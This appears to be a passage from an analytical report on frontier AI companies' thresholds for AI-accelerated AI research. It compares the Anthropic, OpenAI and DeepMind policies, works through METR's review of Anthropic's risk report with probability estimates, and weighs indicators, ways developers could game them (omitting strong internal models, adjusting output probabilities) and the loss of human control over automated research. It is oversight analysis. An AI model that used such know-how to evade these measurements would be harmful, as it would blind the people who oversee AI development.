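| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace without much AI help | More monitoring, security work and outside review |
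| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates, with no figure given | Stricter security and a safety review |
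| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Human teams | Still stricter security and a safety review |

OpenAI's Critical level has the strongest consequence and the highest speed threshold. Progress at twice the old pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, would be far below it. Requiring the speed-up to last for several months prevents a chance result from one model from halting the company, but at five times the old pace, four months of waiting would bring 20 months of progress. OpenAI's fixed 2024 baseline is at least easier to apply than Anthropic's, which requires a judgement about what would have happened without AI. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the hardest to check from outside, since two people could agree on all the data and still disagree about what "substantially" means.

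### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the company's first since it revised its threshold. It covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Model 2 appeared more powerful than Mythos, and that Anthropic did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly.

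The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that the acceleration was 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

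METR published its review on 5 November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Both can be true because the threshold is supposed to give early warning. In the same week, Anthropic wrote in the registration document for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the document, concluded from METR's findings and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

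Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, so the public wording was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close to 2 the estimate was. A later figure, from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, has the same problem. Mowshowitz summarises it as a speed-up of at least 1.5, which would also describe an estimate just below 2.

The review also came late. METR published it 113 days after 15 July. At the 29 AECI points a year that METR measured, capability would have risen by about nine points in that time, more than half a year's progress at the old pace. Part of this delay comes from Anthropic's policy, under which it publishes risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

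### Roughly even odds

METR's later estimate of the acceleration, 1.9 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, can be turned into a rough probability that the true figure is above 2. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, as usually happens with ratios, so it is better to work with logarithms and assume that the errors follow a bell curve there. This is called a log-normal approximation. A 95% interval covers 2 × 1.96 standard errors, so

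standard error = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16

On a log scale, the threshold of 2 is about 0.05 above the estimate of 1.9. That is about a third of a standard error, which leaves a 37% chance that the true ratio is above 2. However, the interval is slightly lopsided even on a log scale. Its midpoint is 2.05, and centring the bell curve there raises the chance to 56%. The odds are therefore close to even, and the difference between 1.9 and 2 is much too small to support a confident "no".

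This calculation includes only the errors that the interval covers. If doubts about which models to include doubled the standard error, the 37% would rise to 44%. Wider uncertainty moves the odds towards even, so it doesn't make it safer to assume that the company is below the threshold. A different central estimate would matter more. With METR's figure of 1.4 for models from all developers and the original standard error, the chance would be about 1%.

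The choice of baseline also has a large effect. METR compared the recent pace with an average of about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year over three generations of models, the ratio would be 1.6 and the chance that it exceeds 2 would be about 9%. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025. If the pace without that help would have been 14 points a year, the ratio would be about 2.1 and the chance that it exceeds 2 would be 59%. Anthropic could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing a fixed number for the baseline.

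### Who should bear the doubt?

With the odds this close, the outcome depends mostly on which side has the burden of proof. The table shows how high the estimate must be under different rules, with the same standard error.

| Rule | Estimate that triggers action |
|---|---|
| Act only when at least 95% sure that progress has doubled | 2.60 |
| Act when a doubling is more likely than not | 2.00 |
| Act unless at least 95% sure that progress has not doubled | 1.54 |

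If the true ratio were rising by 50% a year, the alarms under the strictest and most lenient rules would come more than 15 months apart. An estimate of 1.9 triggers action only under the last rule.

Anthropic's rule has changed in the company's favour. The October 2024 version required the company to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, whereas the current version treats the threshold as crossed if "we determine" that it has been. An estimate of 1.9 could hardly count as sufficiently far from 2, so the older rule would have led to a different answer. The current policy does lean towards caution on causation, because AI's role only has to be plausible.

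The burden of proof reasonably falls on the company, because it has the data, decides what to redact and earns money from continuing. METR applied a similar standard to Anthropic's February risk report when it accepted the report's conclusion but judged that the conclusion was not adequately supported.

The opposing argument is that false alarms take researchers away from other work, including other safety work, and repeated ones may lead staff to ignore the alarm. A halt could also help less careful competitors.

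A simple rule from decision theory weighs these costs. If a needless response costs F and a missed crossing costs M, it is worth acting when the probability of a crossing is above

F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing is four times as bad as responding needlessly, the company should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 20%, which corresponds to an estimate of about 1.75. At 37%, acting is worthwhile if a missed crossing is at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless response. Nobody can precisely calculate the harm from missing a crossing that leads to catastrophe, but anyone who takes the risk seriously would put it well above the cost of an outside review.

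F depends on the response, so a single threshold for all responses is a poor design. An independent review or better logging takes little effort and could start when the probability is 5%. Halting development is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence or a larger danger. Anthropic's worry about less careful competitors applies to a halt but hardly to a review. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible, though the July policy does not define any for AI research.

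### Which indicator should set off the alarm?

Speed of progress is the measure closest to what Anthropic is worried about, but it gives the least warning. By the time it has doubled, the acceleration is already happening, and confirming it may take several model releases. The measure also becomes less reliable as models become too capable for the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

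Labour uplift should rise before overall progress speeds up as much, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips. Under Redwood Research's guesses about how labour contributes to progress, an uplift of 2 makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the pace initially takes an uplift of 5.3. If uplift doubled every six months, it would cross a threshold of 2 more than eight months before the pace of progress doubled. But neither trials nor staff surveys can yet measure an uplift of 2 reliably.

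The share of work that AI leads can reveal a danger that the other measures miss. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two ways in which automated research could make AI riskier. People would understand and control less of the research, and they would have less time to react to new capabilities. A threshold for speed detects only the loss of time. If AI led 90% of the work but the pace of research stayed the same, people could have lost much of their control without the threshold being crossed. But there is no agreed level at which the share of AI-led work becomes dangerous, and a company can raise or lower that share by redefining what counts as a task.

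In theory, the strength of the feedback loop is the most relevant quantity, since it can pass 1 before benchmark scores show any acceleration, but in practice the estimates are too rough to serve as a threshold. The earlier calculation of 0.56 multiplied three uncertain numbers. If each could typically be off by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others, the 95% range for the result would be 0.14 to 2.2, and there would be about a 20% chance that the loop was already above 1.

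| Indicator | Warning time | Likely false alarms | Ways to game it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Short | New training methods, unusually large models | Choosing favourable tests, leaving out strong internal models | Scores of released models |
| Labour uplift | Probably some months | Staff overestimating AI's help | Wording surveys, choosing who answers | Little without trials inside the company |
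| Share of AI-led work | Possibly long | Agents doing routine jobs nobody needed before | Redefining tasks or "led" | Samples of work, if they can see the logs |
| Feedback strength | Longest in theory | A wrong value for the returns to research | Choosing convenient assumptions | The arithmetic, but few of the inputs |

Laboratories usually want their scores to look high, but a safety threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. A laboratory could lower its score by leaving out its strongest models. METR's estimate was 1.9 with Anthropic's unreleased models and about 1.7 with public ones. If the standard error is the same, the chance that the true value is above 2 falls from 37% to 15%. Outsiders therefore need the scores of internal models and the dates when staff began using them.

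A number may also become less trustworthy once people have a reason to manipulate it. When Anthropic published its count of lines of code, it said that it does not reward people for writing more code. If that count determined whether a project could continue, the people running the project would have such a reason.

Combining indicators can reduce false alarms and catch more real accelerations. Suppose a company has three indicators, and each detects 80% of real accelerations but gives a false alarm 30% of the time. If the company acts only when at least two of them signal an acceleration, it detects 90% of real accelerations and has a false alarm 22% of the time. This assumes that the indicators' errors are independent, which is optimistic. One very large model could raise benchmark scores, staff enthusiasm and the AI-led share at once, and one company might be supplying all three numbers.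 Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations as well as companies track their proposed metrics, which would reduce the reliance on one company's data.

### A limit on perplexity

A threshold could also apply to how capable a model is, whatever the pace of progress. A laboratory would then need to show that it had adequate safeguards before training a model beyond the limit. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

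perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that actually came next. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

A limit on a model's level of ability avoids some of the difficulties with Anthropic's threshold, because it needs no baseline pace and applies whether the improvement came from AI, staff or chips. Perplexity also changes smoothly and can be measured during training, before anyone has tested what the model can do.

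The most serious weakness of perplexity is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory that had reached a perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable by putting its compute into reinforcement learning. The 2024 break in capability trends, the biggest recent change in the pace of progress, came with this kind of training, so a perplexity limit might have missed it.

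Perplexity would also be easy to game. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 90%. Its developer could adjust the output to lower the reported probability to 50% while keeping that word ranked first. Perplexity on that word would rise from 1.1 to 2. Independent testers with full access to the model could detect such a crude adjustment, though perhaps not subtler ones.

Limits on training compute are easier to verify, because chips and electricity are hard to hide, but a fixed limit allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^27 operations today will need only 10^26 in about two years. If AI is speeding up the research, the capability allowed under the limit will grow even faster.

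### If the indicators settle nothing

At the CSET workshop, most participants with strong views belonged to one of two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not be enough to settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. It could be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out.

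For example, suppose next year AI leads 60% of a laboratory's research while progress stays at twice its old pace. Someone who expects bottlenecks would conclude that the remaining human work is limiting progress and will continue to do so. Someone who expects an explosion would reply that the last bottlenecks are about to disappear. Both explanations fit the data, and each person could have written theirs before seeing it.

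It would help to have both groups state their predictions in advance, because an indicator that can't decide between their complete theories could still rule out the more extreme versions of each. The group expecting an explosion would have to say how much progress should speed up as AI's share rose from 60% to 80%, and a flat trend would then count against it. The other group would have to say what pace it considers impossible.

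People can also agree on precautions without agreeing on a theory. Participants at the workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and justified preparing now. Toner and colleagues are particularly concerned about strategic surprise, in which research accelerates enormously inside a company and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems begin to act in the world. Even noisy indicators make that less likely if someone outside the company sees them in time.

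When the CSET report came out in January 2026, almost all information about the automation of AI research came from what companies chose to release. Some transparency laws for frontier AI had recently come into effect, but they did not focus on this automation. Toner and colleagues therefore recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones, and they set out options for governments to make them more visible. A legal duty to report would also make the data more useful for setting thresholds, because a company could no longer stop publishing a number as it approached the threshold.
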